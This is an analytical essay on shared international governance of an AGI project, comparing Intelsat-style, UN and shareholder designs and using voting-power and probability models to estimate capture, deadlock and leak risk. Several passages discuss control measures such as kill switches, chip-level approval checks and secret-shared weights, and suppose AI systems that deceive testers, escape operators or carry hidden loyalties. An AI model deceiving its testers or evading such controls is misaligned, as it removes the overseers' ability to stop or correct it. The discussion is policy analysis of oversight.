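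The emergency powers would require much more shared authority than the rest of the plan. A government gives up little by accepting training funds or a common format for incident reports, but a lot by letting an international body stop its companies' research. The contributors favour decisions by consensus. If that rule applied in emergencies, a country could block a halt to its own research.

They recognise that powerful countries can withdraw from international commitments and that several UN bodies share the work on AI without enough coordination. Forethought fears stalemate in the Security Council over a UN project to build AGI, and Bostrom doubts that such a project, with staff from nearly 200 countries, could keep its secrets. These objections are weaker against a body that writes rules and spreads knowledge.

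The contributors also criticise export controls and rule-making by "small cliques". Many of them work for institutions with a stake in the matter, because China is the main target of American controls on AI chips. The participation figures, however, come from a UN advisory body and do not depend on this criticism.

### Shares in place of government control

Bostrom suggests spreading ownership of AGI without giving several governments joint control. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could fund them by buying shares. The country where a company was based, probably the United States, would regulate it and could stop it from training or releasing a dangerous system.

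Bostrom would limit any one country's holding, perhaps to 20%. Shares could carry different numbers of votes, and a company might reserve the shares with the most votes for founders, or for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. Other governments could regulate the company's products in their own countries, press the host government through diplomacy and, in some cases, sue in American courts.

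The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or force out foreign investors. To make this promise credible, the company could place data centres in several countries and let foreign governments shut down those in the United States. For example, nine countries might each use a key to send regular approval messages. The data centres would run only while at least four countries' messages arrived, so at least six countries would have to withhold approval to stop them.

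Bostrom's reasons are mostly practical. Property and company law already exist, so governments could start at once, while a new treaty organisation might take years. Foreign investors would share in the profits, which might make their governments less eager to race or to sabotage the project.

Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people share something equally and the rest have none of it, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else would score about 0.96. He estimates that global share ownership would score 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

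The comparison covers votes and profits but not the power to order a halt, which the American government would hold under either arrangement. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence and that rival states might still build their own AGI. He calls the model "very imperfect" but more realistic than the alternatives.

Worldwide ownership could give a company some reason to be careful. In the testing example, a state that bore 25 of the 100 in damage wanted only one month of tests. Shareholders who together bore 40 would want two months, because they would gain 8 from the first and 4 from the second, each at a cost of 3. But Olson's free-rider problem also applies to shareholders, since one with a small stake has little reason to study the risks or to vote.

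### The designs compared

| Design | Who belongs | What it supplies | Who pays | Who decides | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety project | The US, the UK, companies and civil society first, then many countries | Safety research | Participants, by pooling contributions | Project leaders, with no set voting rule | Published findings |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other investors | AGI and limits on other training | Members and private investors | Governments, mostly by equity | Model access, trade and some profits, if in good standing |
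| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI powers | Advanced models | Members, in money or in kind | Managers under members' oversight | Possible research partnerships |
| UN framework | All states | Rules, monitoring, aid and emergency response | UN and development-bank funds, with some private money | States, by consensus | No state is outside |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | AGI | Shareholders | Company boards and the host government | A chance to buy shares, and control over AI products at home |

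The Intelsat plan and the bridge-power partnership would both put advanced AI under the control of several governments, but only the Intelsat plan would also restrict training elsewhere. The joint safety project would require the least of its members and provide the clearest public good to outsiders, but it would do nothing to stop a government or company that ignored its findings.

### What governments have set up so far

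None of the five designs exists in full. The EU has planned large public data centres that a bridge-power partnership could use, and foreigners can already buy shares in some leading AI developers, including Alphabet and Meta.

The newest intergovernmental body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China first proposed it in July 2025, as Gokce reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon as founding members.

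President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and governance and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims do not include approving or halting a member's AI development. WAICO gives its members a new forum, but more than 160 countries were not among its founders. It is also outside the UN system. Zeng and his colleagues, who want the UN at the centre of AI governance, had nevertheless cited the proposal for WAICO as a Chinese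 contribution.

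## Whether shared decision power resists capture

One reason to share control of an AGI project is to prevent capture, in which one actor or a small group uses a shared institution or AI system for its own ends. A president might use a national AGI project to escape the limits that courts and elections impose, but this would be harder if other governments had a say in the project.

Two of Forethought's 2026 notes contain the argument, which runs as follows:

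1. Each government in a joint project fears domination by the others, so it will insist on checks.
2. Few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so most of the members' leaders are very unlikely to want it at the same time.
3. If one member becomes authoritarian, Forethought reasons, the others can oppose it.
4. A coalition of democracies is therefore less likely than a single democracy to put AGI at the service of an autocrat.

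The argument that shared decision power resists capture is strong for decisions that need the consent of several independent governments, but much weaker where one government has most of the votes or physically holds the machines.

### Six of nine governments

Suppose that nine governments run a project and that each has a 10% chance of falling to a would-be autocrat during its lifetime. Important decisions need the agreement of six. If the governments fall independently, the chance that exactly k of them fall is:

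C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k governments from nine. Adding the results for six, seven, eight and nine gives about 0.00006, or 1 in 16,000. A project under just one of these governments would have a 1 in 10 chance of capture, so sharing seems to make it more than 1,500 times safer.

Most of that protection comes from assuming independence. Democracies go through the same wars and financial crises, and authoritarian movements copy one another across borders. Governments that rely on the same AI systems for advice could also fall together if someone had tampered with those systems. The table keeps the rule of six and changes how the governments fall:

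| How governments fall | Chance that at least six of nine fall |
|---|---|
| Independently, with a 10% chance each | 0.006% |
| In three blocs of three, with a 10% chance for each bloc | 2.8% |
| Independently, but with an added 5% chance of a shock that takes all nine | 5.0% |

The shock makes capture of the shared project almost 800 times more likely. It also raises a single state's risk from 10% to 14.5%, so the shared project would still be about a third as likely to be captured. That advantage is worth having, but it is far smaller than in the first calculation.

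There is little evidence for the 10% figure or any other. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, 31% approved. This is some reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to a project open to all countries. But the respondents were citizens, and those who seek high office may want power more than most people do.

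### Bargaining for checks

A government that fears domination has a reason to demand checks, but it also needs the bargaining power to get them. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments negotiating the original Intelsat first considered threatening to build a rival system. They then realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

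America's allies have more to bargain with over AGI, because the United States depends on them for parts of the chip supply chain. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or build their own "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company set up to compete with Boeing. Forethought admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

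That belief could also weaken their position. Forethought argues that other countries would join because they might otherwise lose nearly all control over AGI and its benefits. A government that fears exclusion more than it fears an unequal partnership may accept weak checks to get in. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would still control most of what happens.

### Counting the votes

Under that plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, the eight other founders together 15%, and countries in good standing 10%, leaving 23% for later buyers. Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies would have no votes.

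The United States could win ordinary decisions alone, so an autocrat would need to capture only the US government to control them. If that has a 10% chance of happening, the nine-member project is no safer for these decisions than one run by the United States alone.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could veto them, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes, but it could not pass them alone. An autocrat in Washington would also need the consent of five of the other eight founders. If each founder's government independently had a 10% chance of being captured, the probability of capturing the United States and at least five others would be about 0.00004.

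The protection depends heavily on the founders' separate consent, but the draft treaty asks only for a two-thirds "vote share". It does not specify whether this means two-thirds of all equity or two-thirds of the equity that carries votes. If only voting equity counts, the American share depends on who owns the rest:

| Who can vote | Total voting equity | American share | Can the US pass major decisions alone? |
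|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders, because governments buy the 23% | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing, because companies buy the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The middle row would also apply at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. The last row is possible because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries but not for non-members in good standing. If the two-thirds rule counted all equity, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of support in every case. The treaty's wording on which equity counts could therefore determine whether an autocrat has to capture six governments or one.

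The American veto would also make it hard to act against the United States. Under the draft, enforcing the treaty and amending it are both major decisions, so the United States could block any attempt to punish its own violations. Starting or stopping a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States might control that alone unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, said otherwise. The other members are least able to oppose a member that turns authoritarian when that member is the most powerful.

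Forethought would fix each country's votes in advance to prevent another kind of capture. If votes followed population, a country could outvote the others by using advanced AI to gain citizens very quickly, whether digital ones or children raised by robots. But Forethought recognises that fixed votes could become badly out of proportion as populations change.

### Voting weight and voting power

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives an example in which three voters have 4, 2 and 1 votes, and a decision needs at least 4 votes. The largest voter decides everything, and the other two have no power despite holding three-sevenths of the votes.

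From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result of a weighted vote in the Council of the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU's Council. Luxembourg had one vote, the other five members had two or four each, and a decision needed 12. The other members' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

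The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence. List every coalition with enough votes to win, and call a member critical if the coalition would lose without it. If ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which member i is critical, that member's index is:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Applying it to the Intelsat-style plan is simple if each group of shareholders votes as a bloc, all the equity carries votes and two-thirds is the only requirement. Six coalitions can then pass a major decision. All of them include the United States, together with the other founders, the later buyers or both:

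| Group | Votes | Winning coalitions in which it is critical | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 6 | 60% |
| Later buyers | 23 | 2 | 20% |
| Other founders | 15 | 2 | 20% |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Like Luxembourg, the countries in good standing have votes that never change the result. Together with the United States they have 62 votes, too few to win, and any winning coalition would still win without them. The other founders have fewer votes than the later buyers but the same power, because either group can give the United States the votes it needs.

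Voting power indices can give very different results because they rest on different assumptions about how coalitions form. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely, while the Shapley–Shubik index averages over every order in which members could join a coalition. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) compares the two for a body in which one voter has 20% of the votes and 200 small voters share the rest equally. The large voter's power is about 98% on the Banzhaf index and 25% on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf figure is so high because 200 small voters choosing at random would split almost evenly, leaving the large voter to decide the outcome.

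Neither index, in its basic form, accounts for bribes, threats or friendships. They are useful for finding members whose votes can never change the outcome under a proposed rule, but they cannot predict how those members will behave.

### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has used weighted voting for decades. The United States has 16.49% of the votes on its Board of Governors, where all 191 member countries have a seat. Petróczy calculates that this gives the United States 23.26% of the power over decisions that need a simple majority, as measured by the Banzhaf index.

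Some of the most important decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States is the only country with more than 15%, so it alone can block such a decision. Japan, China and Germany would have to act together to do the same. The index misleadingly omits this difference. At the 85% threshold, the American index falls to 2.90%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's, because a winning coalition needs nearly all the large members and each of them is usually critical.

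An outside power could not capture these decisions without US agreement. But the United States can also protect its own position, because changes to the members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, need 85% of the vote. A veto therefore protects an institution from capture by others but not by the veto's holder, who can use it to block reform.

Petróczy finds that IMF members' power most closely matches their share of the votes when decisions need 58% or 59% of the votes. At 58%, the United States would have 16.93% of the power, close to its vote share. Raising the threshold from a simple majority would make the IMF less able to act, because the share of possible coalitions that could pass a decision would fall from about half to 26%.

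The IMF also shows that a large membership does not necessarily make an institution hard to capture. Because votes are weighted, nine countries can form a majority on the Board of Governors, according to Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues. A smaller Executive Board makes most daily decisions. Its 25 directors mostly represent groups of countries, and seven of them can form a majority. Adding another hundred small members to an AGI project would make it more representative, but might barely change the number of governments an autocrat had to control.

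### Intelsat's changing American share

Intelsat is a more hopeful precedent, because the United States gave up much of its voting power there. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. According to Forethought, 14 kinds of important decision still needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win at least some European support.

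For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share. If those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

Permanent agreements took effect in 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* limited any one governor to 40% of the votes on the board and divided any excess equally among the others. When governors could not agree unanimously on a matter of substance, a decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes.

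A country with 40% of the vote could defeat a proposal under the two-thirds rule, because the others had only 60%. It could not defeat a proposal that all but three governors supported. On a board of 20, for example, 17 governors could overrule the United States. Designers of an AGI project could copy this arrangement, which gives the largest contributor substantial influence but no veto when almost everyone else disagrees.

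According to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the American signatory held only 19% of Intelsat by the mid-1990s, though this was still the largest share. Governments privatised the organisation in 2001.

The Americans had reasons to accept this decline that may not apply to AGI. They wanted an agreement quickly, and both sides expected the American lead in satellite technology to shrink. The United States promised to renegotiate later, and in return it kept control while Intelsat made its most important early choices, such as using satellites that stay above the same point on Earth. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse a similar bargain if it expected AGI to increase its dominance.

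Under the Intelsat-style plan for AGI, members also might not settle on permanent arrangements until five years after developing AGI. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the United States might by then be strong enough to ignore the other members. Intelsat shows that a dominant state will share votes when it expects its dominance to fade. But satellites gave no member the power to overpower its partners, so its history can't show whether votes would restrain a state that had such power.

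### Who holds the machines

Votes matter only if the people who control the computers respect them. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States, so the US government could send in troops or order the operators to obey it.

Britain likewise had a promise of shared control over nuclear weapons but no way to enforce it. Under a secret agreement in 1943, it pooled its research with the United States, and each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The main laboratories and factories were in the United States. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the US government from sharing most nuclear information with other countries, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

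Involving more governments can even increase the danger if each of the nine founders keeps a complete copy of the model weights, because an autocrat would then need to capture only one of them to seize the AGI. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one would be is 61%. If using the weights instead required six of the nine founders, the chance of an autocrat gaining control would again be about 0.006%.

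A standard way to split access is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979. For example, to let any two of three people recover the secret number 7, the project could take the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on it. Someone with one point learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret. To require six of nine founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine, and the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights.

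This protects weights in storage, but once the founders have unlocked a model and are running it, a host government that seizes the data centre may be able to copy the weights from the machines' memory. A kill switch meant for that situation fails if it relies on a stop signal and the host blocks the signal. Machines that needed regular approval messages from several countries to keep running would instead stop if the host blocked the messages. To keep them running, the host would have to alter the hardware, so the approval check would need to be built into the chips and hard to remove.

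If every founder can use the switch alone, so can an autocrat who takes over one of them. If there is a 61% chance that an autocrat takes over at least one founder, there is the same chance that an autocrat will be able to shut the project down, or threaten to. That is still better than letting an autocrat run it. Washington might more readily accept a milder version that lets each founder disable only its own share of the chips.

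Spreading data centres across several countries gives the other members a way to retaliate. Bostrom notes that governments could seize the facilities on their own territory if the United States broke its promises. They would then have half the computing power, but they could run the best models only if they also had the weights. The United States would keep the other half, which might be enough to stay ahead.

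The AI itself could provide another safeguard. The draft treaty calls for limits on how the project instructs its models, so that they are not loyal to any one country or person. Such a model might refuse to help a government that seized it. But someone with the weights could try to retrain it, and the other members would need a reliable way to check that nobody had already given it a hidden loyalty.

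Foreign partners could also make a seizure harder to hide. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. Even in a working democracy, secrecy kept the project from most of the usual democratic checks. Staff from eight other governments, with access to the control rooms and training records, might notice if an American leader began to use an AGI project for private ends. Their warning would be valuable even if the partners could not stop the leader by themselves.

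### Members that collude or sell their votes

The members of a joint project might agree to misuse it. Under the Intelsat-style plan, the nine founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so they could pass any major decision against the wishes of all other countries. For example, they could declare a rival no longer in good standing, which would end its share of the profits and its trade in AI products. Each founder would seek protection from the other eight because it feared domination, but none of them has the same reason to protect the rest of the world.

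Forethought replies that moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies matters much more than moving from that coalition to the whole world. Going from one person to a hundred million increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds about one more. This is a reasonable way to count if the aim is to include a wide range of moral views, so that no single person's mistakes shape the future. But it gives little indication of how the coalition would treat everyone else. The nine founding countries have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. They could hold many moral views and still agree to keep most of the gains from AGI.

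Citizens of the member countries could also lose out. If all nine governments wanted AI systems that could monitor political opponents, none would have a reason to object, because none would be threatened by the others' having them. The draft treaty offers outside countries in good standing a promise not to use AI to persecute people on a country's own soil, but enforcing any of its promises takes a two-thirds vote of the same governments. Citizens would have to rely for protection largely on their own courts, newspapers and elections, which a government with AGI might be able to weaken.

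Bribery and threats also weaken the probability argument, because an autocrat would target vulnerable governments rather than wait for governments to fall at random. Suppose that the United States has already fallen and that its leader needs five of the other eight founders. If each has an independent 10% chance of falling, the leader gets enough of them about 0.04% of the time. Now suppose that the leader uses money, threats or cheap access to AGI to raise the chance to 50% for each of the five most vulnerable founders, while the other three stay at 10%. The leader then succeeds about 8% of the time, nearly 200 times as often.

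Rules that give each country an equal vote are especially open to bribery, since New Zealand's consent would be worth as much as Germany's and might cost far less. Rules that count only weighted votes make small members hardly worth bribing, but give more power to the largest. The fuller version of the Intelsat-style plan requires both kinds of majority, so an autocrat would need the support of large members and several small ones. Bribery would still be possible, and an AGI project would give a corrupt leader an unusual amount to offer.

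### A shared monopoly or regulated companies

Even a well-protected joint project would concentrate AGI in one place. If someone captured it, others might have no comparable AI system to resist them with. Forethought shares this worry.

Suppose that five companies of similar strength develop AGI, that each has an independent 10% chance of capture, and that an autocrat would need to capture three of them to dominate the others. The chance that at least three are captured is about 0.9%, which is lower than the 2.8% for nine governments in three blocs but higher than the 0.006% for nine independent governments. A shared project is safer than competition only if its members are independent enough to make up for the lack of rivals.

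The companies may not be independent either. If all five are in the United States, an autocratic president could take them over together, and the risk would return to at least 10%. The risk would also be 10% if one company pulled far ahead, because an autocrat would then need to take over only that one.

Bostrom thinks that existing property rights may restrain a government better than a new system designed for AGI. Wealthy and powerful shareholders at home and abroad would have their own reasons to oppose a seizure of the company. The company could also use the legal structures that multinational firms already use to deter expropriation. This argument is reasonable for ordinary politics, but an autocrat who expected AGI to bring overwhelming power might care much less about angry investors or a falling stock market.

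Companies can also be captured from within. In Bostrom's example of a company with worldwide shareholders, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If the company had issued a million one-vote shares and a thousand 1,000-vote shares, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes with only 0.1% of the shares. Forethought adds that nobody designed company boards to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with the company's largest shareholders or stop obeying them once it had AGI.

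Forethought also expects the host government to step in if a private company gets close to AGI, which would produce a hurried government project without foreign partners. If that is right, the realistic options are to leave control to a single government later or to share it early, while other countries can still bargain for a founders' vote and a way to stop the machines.

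## Delay, deadlock and diluted responsibility

Requiring the consent of six of nine governments makes a shared AGI project hard for one autocrat to capture. It also lets any four governments block a measure that the other five want urgently, so sharing power slows decisions and sometimes prevents them.

### The price of consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule people would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. External costs, which are what a person loses through other people's decisions, fall as a rule requires more consent and reach zero under unanimity, since nobody will agree to their own harm. Decision-making costs, which are the effort of reaching agreement plus the value of agreements never reached, rise with the number who must consent. The best rule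 requires the number of people k that minimises C(k) + D(k), where C(k) is the external cost and D(k) is the decision-making cost when k people must agree.

Suppose each of nine governments independently has a 30% chance of opposing a needed measure and a 30% chance of supporting a harmful one. The last column of the table shows how long the consents would take to arrive if all nine were in favour and each took five days on average to reply. The times are based on the assumption that a government that has not yet replied is as likely to reply on one day as on any other.

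| Consents required | Needed measure fails | Harmful measure passes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 96% | 0.6 days |
| 5 (simple majority) | 10% | 10% | 3.7 days |
| 6 | 27% | 2.5% | 5.0 days |
| 7 | 54% | 0.4% | 6.6 days |
| 9 (unanimity) | 96% | 0.002% | 14.1 days |

The 27% failure rate doesn't depend much on the governments voting independently. If they voted as three blocs of three, it would be 22%. A veto would change the rate more. If the six governments in favor had to include the United States, as they would for major decisions under the Intelsat-style plan, a needed measure would fail 44% of the time.

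The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the members lose 10 when a needed measure is blocked and 100 when a harmful one passes, and the two kinds of proposal are equally common, requiring six consents is the best rule in this example. The average loss for each pair of proposals is then 5.2, compared with 10.9 under simple majority and 9.6 under unanimity. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about simple majority and recommended different rules for different activities. They would require near-unanimity where a decision could severely harm an individual, as when a government redefines property rights.

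Bargaining gets much harder as the required level of agreement approaches unanimity. Suppose that a deal is worth 10 to each of nine governments. If all must agree, the last to sign can demand up to 80 in total from the other eight, and so can any government that pretends to be reluctant. Buchanan and Tullock expected holdouts' rewards to be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". If only six must agree, the others can replace a holdout with another government.

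Adding members can therefore make decisions easier if the number who must consent stays the same. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock compare a group that needs every member's consent to a larger group that needs consent from only that same number of members. If each government has a 30% chance of opposing a proposal, a group of five that needs all five to consent will fail to agree 83% of the time, while a group of nine that needs any five will fail only 10% of the time.

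Buchanan and Tullock's theory fits an AGI project imperfectly, because it assumes that people choosing the rules cannot predict which side of later votes they will be on. The United States would know from the start that it had the most computing power and the most to lose from being outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock warned that their theory has little relevance where one predictable coalition already has a clear advantage.

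### Decisions due within days

A government that learns that an AI system is deceiving its testers, or that thieves are copying its weights, may have only days to act. Most treaties can survive slower decisions. A month's delay in cutting carbon emissions, for example, adds a little to a problem that builds up over decades.

If a system has a 2% chance of escaping its operators' control each day, the chance that it escapes before it is shut down is 6% if the shutdown takes three days, 18% if it takes ten and 70% if it takes 60. Intelsat's members had to wait 60 days before the voting requirement for some urgent decisions fell.

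One way to reduce delay is to delegate emergency powers. Buchanan and Tullock observed that letting one person decide for everyone is the best rule if only the time and effort of reaching a decision count. But that person may harm the rest. An AGI project could limit this danger by allowing its director to order a halt of up to two weeks, but not to start a training run, release a model or change its instructions. A bad director could still waste two weeks at a time, but the members could stop this by replacing the director.

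Delegation helps only if somebody notices the danger and the operators obey. Stopping the system may also be unsafe once hospitals or power grids depend on it, so the members would need to agree beforehand on which services to keep running.

### Stopping and proceeding

Failing to stop a dangerous training run could do far more harm than stopping a safe one. If the losses in the earlier example are reversed, so that failing to order a needed halt means a loss of 100 and ordering an unneeded one means a loss of 10, the best rule becomes four consents, with an average loss of 5.2. Requiring six would raise the average loss to 27.3.

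When several governments jointly control a training run, the effect of a deadlock depends on whether permission to train expires or continues by default. If permission expires each month unless six of nine governments renew it, any four can stop the run by withholding their consent, and a deadlock results in a pause. If permission continues until six governments revoke it, training continues during a deadlock.

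Forethought's Intelsat-style plan goes further, with kill switches that every founder's leaders could reach and a six-of-nine rule for decrypting the weights. If one founder could use the switches alone, any government that recognised a danger could stop the project, but false alarms would also be common. If each of nine governments had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, at least one would do so 61% of the time. Requiring three governments to agree would cut that to 5%. If each government had a 70% chance of recognising a real danger, at least three would still recognise it 99.6% of the time.

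A government might also order a halt for selfish reasons. Buchanan and Tullock considered a town where any resident could order street repairs at public expense. Each resident would order too many, because they would get most of the benefit and pay a small part of the cost. A kill switch creates a similar problem. The eight founders other than the United States would each own, on average, just under 2% of the project. If a halt cost the project $100 million a day, a founder with that share would bear about $2 million of it and could demand a large payment to end the halt.

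The strength of this threat depends on how long a single government can keep the project closed. If six of nine must agree to resume, a government that halts the project alone needs three allies to keep it closed after a vote. A vote within two days would limit the loss to $200 million, while a vote after 30 days would let it reach $3 billion. But a quick vote gives investigators less time to find out whether the danger was real. One compromise is to let one government stop work for two days, three governments for a month, and four for as long as they object.

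The members could also charge a government for halts that independent investigators later found baseless. Buchanan and Tullock noted that user charges can partly substitute for stricter voting rules, because people stop demanding things at others' expense. But a charge might discourage an honest government from raising a warning when its evidence is incomplete, so it should apply only to clear abuse.

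Governments could lower the stakes of each vote by approving a training run in small steps. They might approve a tenth of the run, examine the results and vote again. Buchanan and Tullock showed that two traders have less to gain from hard bargaining when they exchange a little at a time. A government looking for a bribe would similarly gain less from each vote, though there would be more votes to delay.

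### The Security Council veto

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block action against itself. A substantive resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no vote against it from a permanent member. If each permanent member had an independent 30% chance of objecting, vetoes alone would stop 83% of resolutions.

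The UN Security Council can still act quickly when its five permanent members agree or abstain. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council condemned the invasion and demanded a withdrawal the same day. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution that 11 members supported. The Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly through a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5, but it had no power to enforce the demand.

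The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and both are permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Council might act within a day against a dangerous laboratory in a small country, but either power could veto action against its own laboratories, as the United States could under the Intelsat-style plan.

If the UN Security Council fails to agree, a war continues, whereas an AGI project that needed fresh permission to train would stop. A veto over that permission would therefore favour caution. But permission matters only if the project's members control the chips or the weights. Otherwise a state that lost the vote could continue alone, as Russia did in Ukraine.

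An AI treaty could also bar a government from voting on an emergency at its own laboratory. The UN Charter already requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, though not from votes on enforcement. The great powers insisted on their veto when they founded the UN, and a leading AI state might demand a veto as a condition of joining.

### More places for secrets to leak

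Forethought lists harder information security among the drawbacks of adding governments to an AGI project. Suppose that each government with full access has an independent 2% chance a year of leaking the project's most important secrets. The chance that at least one government leaks them in a given year is then 17% if nine governments have full access, and 6% if only three of the nine do.

The Manhattan Project lost secrets through a foreign partner when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both Americans, did the same. Foreign partners added one route for leaks to a project that already had others. The danger is greater with AI, because the Soviet Union still had to build factories and produce plutonium, while a thief with model weights needs only enough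 computing power to run them.

The usual reply is to divide the work into compartments, so that each person sees only what their job requires. A government can check the results of a safety test, for example, without holding the model's weights. But withholding files from foreign staff also makes it easier for the host to hide misuse. Members might reasonably give a few foreign inspectors access to everything and keep the rest of each delegation out of the most sensitive work.

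### Sites, contracts and ITER

ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is often cited as a model for a joint AI project and as a warning against one. The American and Soviet leaders proposed it in 1985. The seven members (China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) did not sign the agreement to build it until 2006.

Part of that time went on choosing a site. By December 2003, according to the European Commission (2006), negotiations had reached a stand-off over Europe's candidate, which was competing with one in Japan. The parties chose the French site in 2005, and Japan received extra jobs and contracts in return. The dates for running the reactor then moved repeatedly:

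| Plan adopted or proposed | Start of operation | Start with deuterium and tritium, the full fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The move from 2025 to 2034 overstates the latest delay. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the earlier plan began with a brief, low-energy test, while the new one begins with a more complete machine. The use of full fusion fuel slipped by four years. ITER attributed the changes to the Covid-19 pandemic, first-of-a-kind parts, quality problems and overoptimistic planning, and did not mention deadlock among its members.

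An organisation that depends on its members for money has reasons not to blame them, and earlier reviews found that shared control had made ITER's problems worse. Each member manufactures its own share of the components. Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* (2014) reports that American reviewers doubted whether the central staff had enough expertise to fit together parts from so many countries. Another review criticised ITER for reserving key technical posts for particular nationalities instead of hiring the best candidates. The United States added to its own costs by limiting its contribution to $225 million a year. The head of the American ITER office estimated that removing the limit could save as much as $500 million.

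Formal voting was a smaller problem. Under the treaty clause reprinted in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*, members try to reach consensus on most issues and use weighted votes if they fail. In 2014 they unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation of an outside management review, according to Fusion Power Associates. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of its 2024 schedule and spending less than planned. This suggests that seven governments can run a difficult project competently after a bad start, though it is weak evidence of efficiency because the schedule had just been relaxed.

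A single government might not have done much better. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser-fusion laboratory, also opened years late and far over budget. Some of ITER's delays came from technical difficulty, and its history does not show how many a national project would have avoided.

An AGI project could face similar disputes over data centres and contracts. It could avoid some of ITER's problems by collecting money and hiring one or more companies to develop AGI, as Forethought proposes, instead of having each member build a different part. Delay would also have different effects than at ITER. A few extra years might give researchers more time to make AGI safe if the project had no close rival, but the members could lose their lead if it did.

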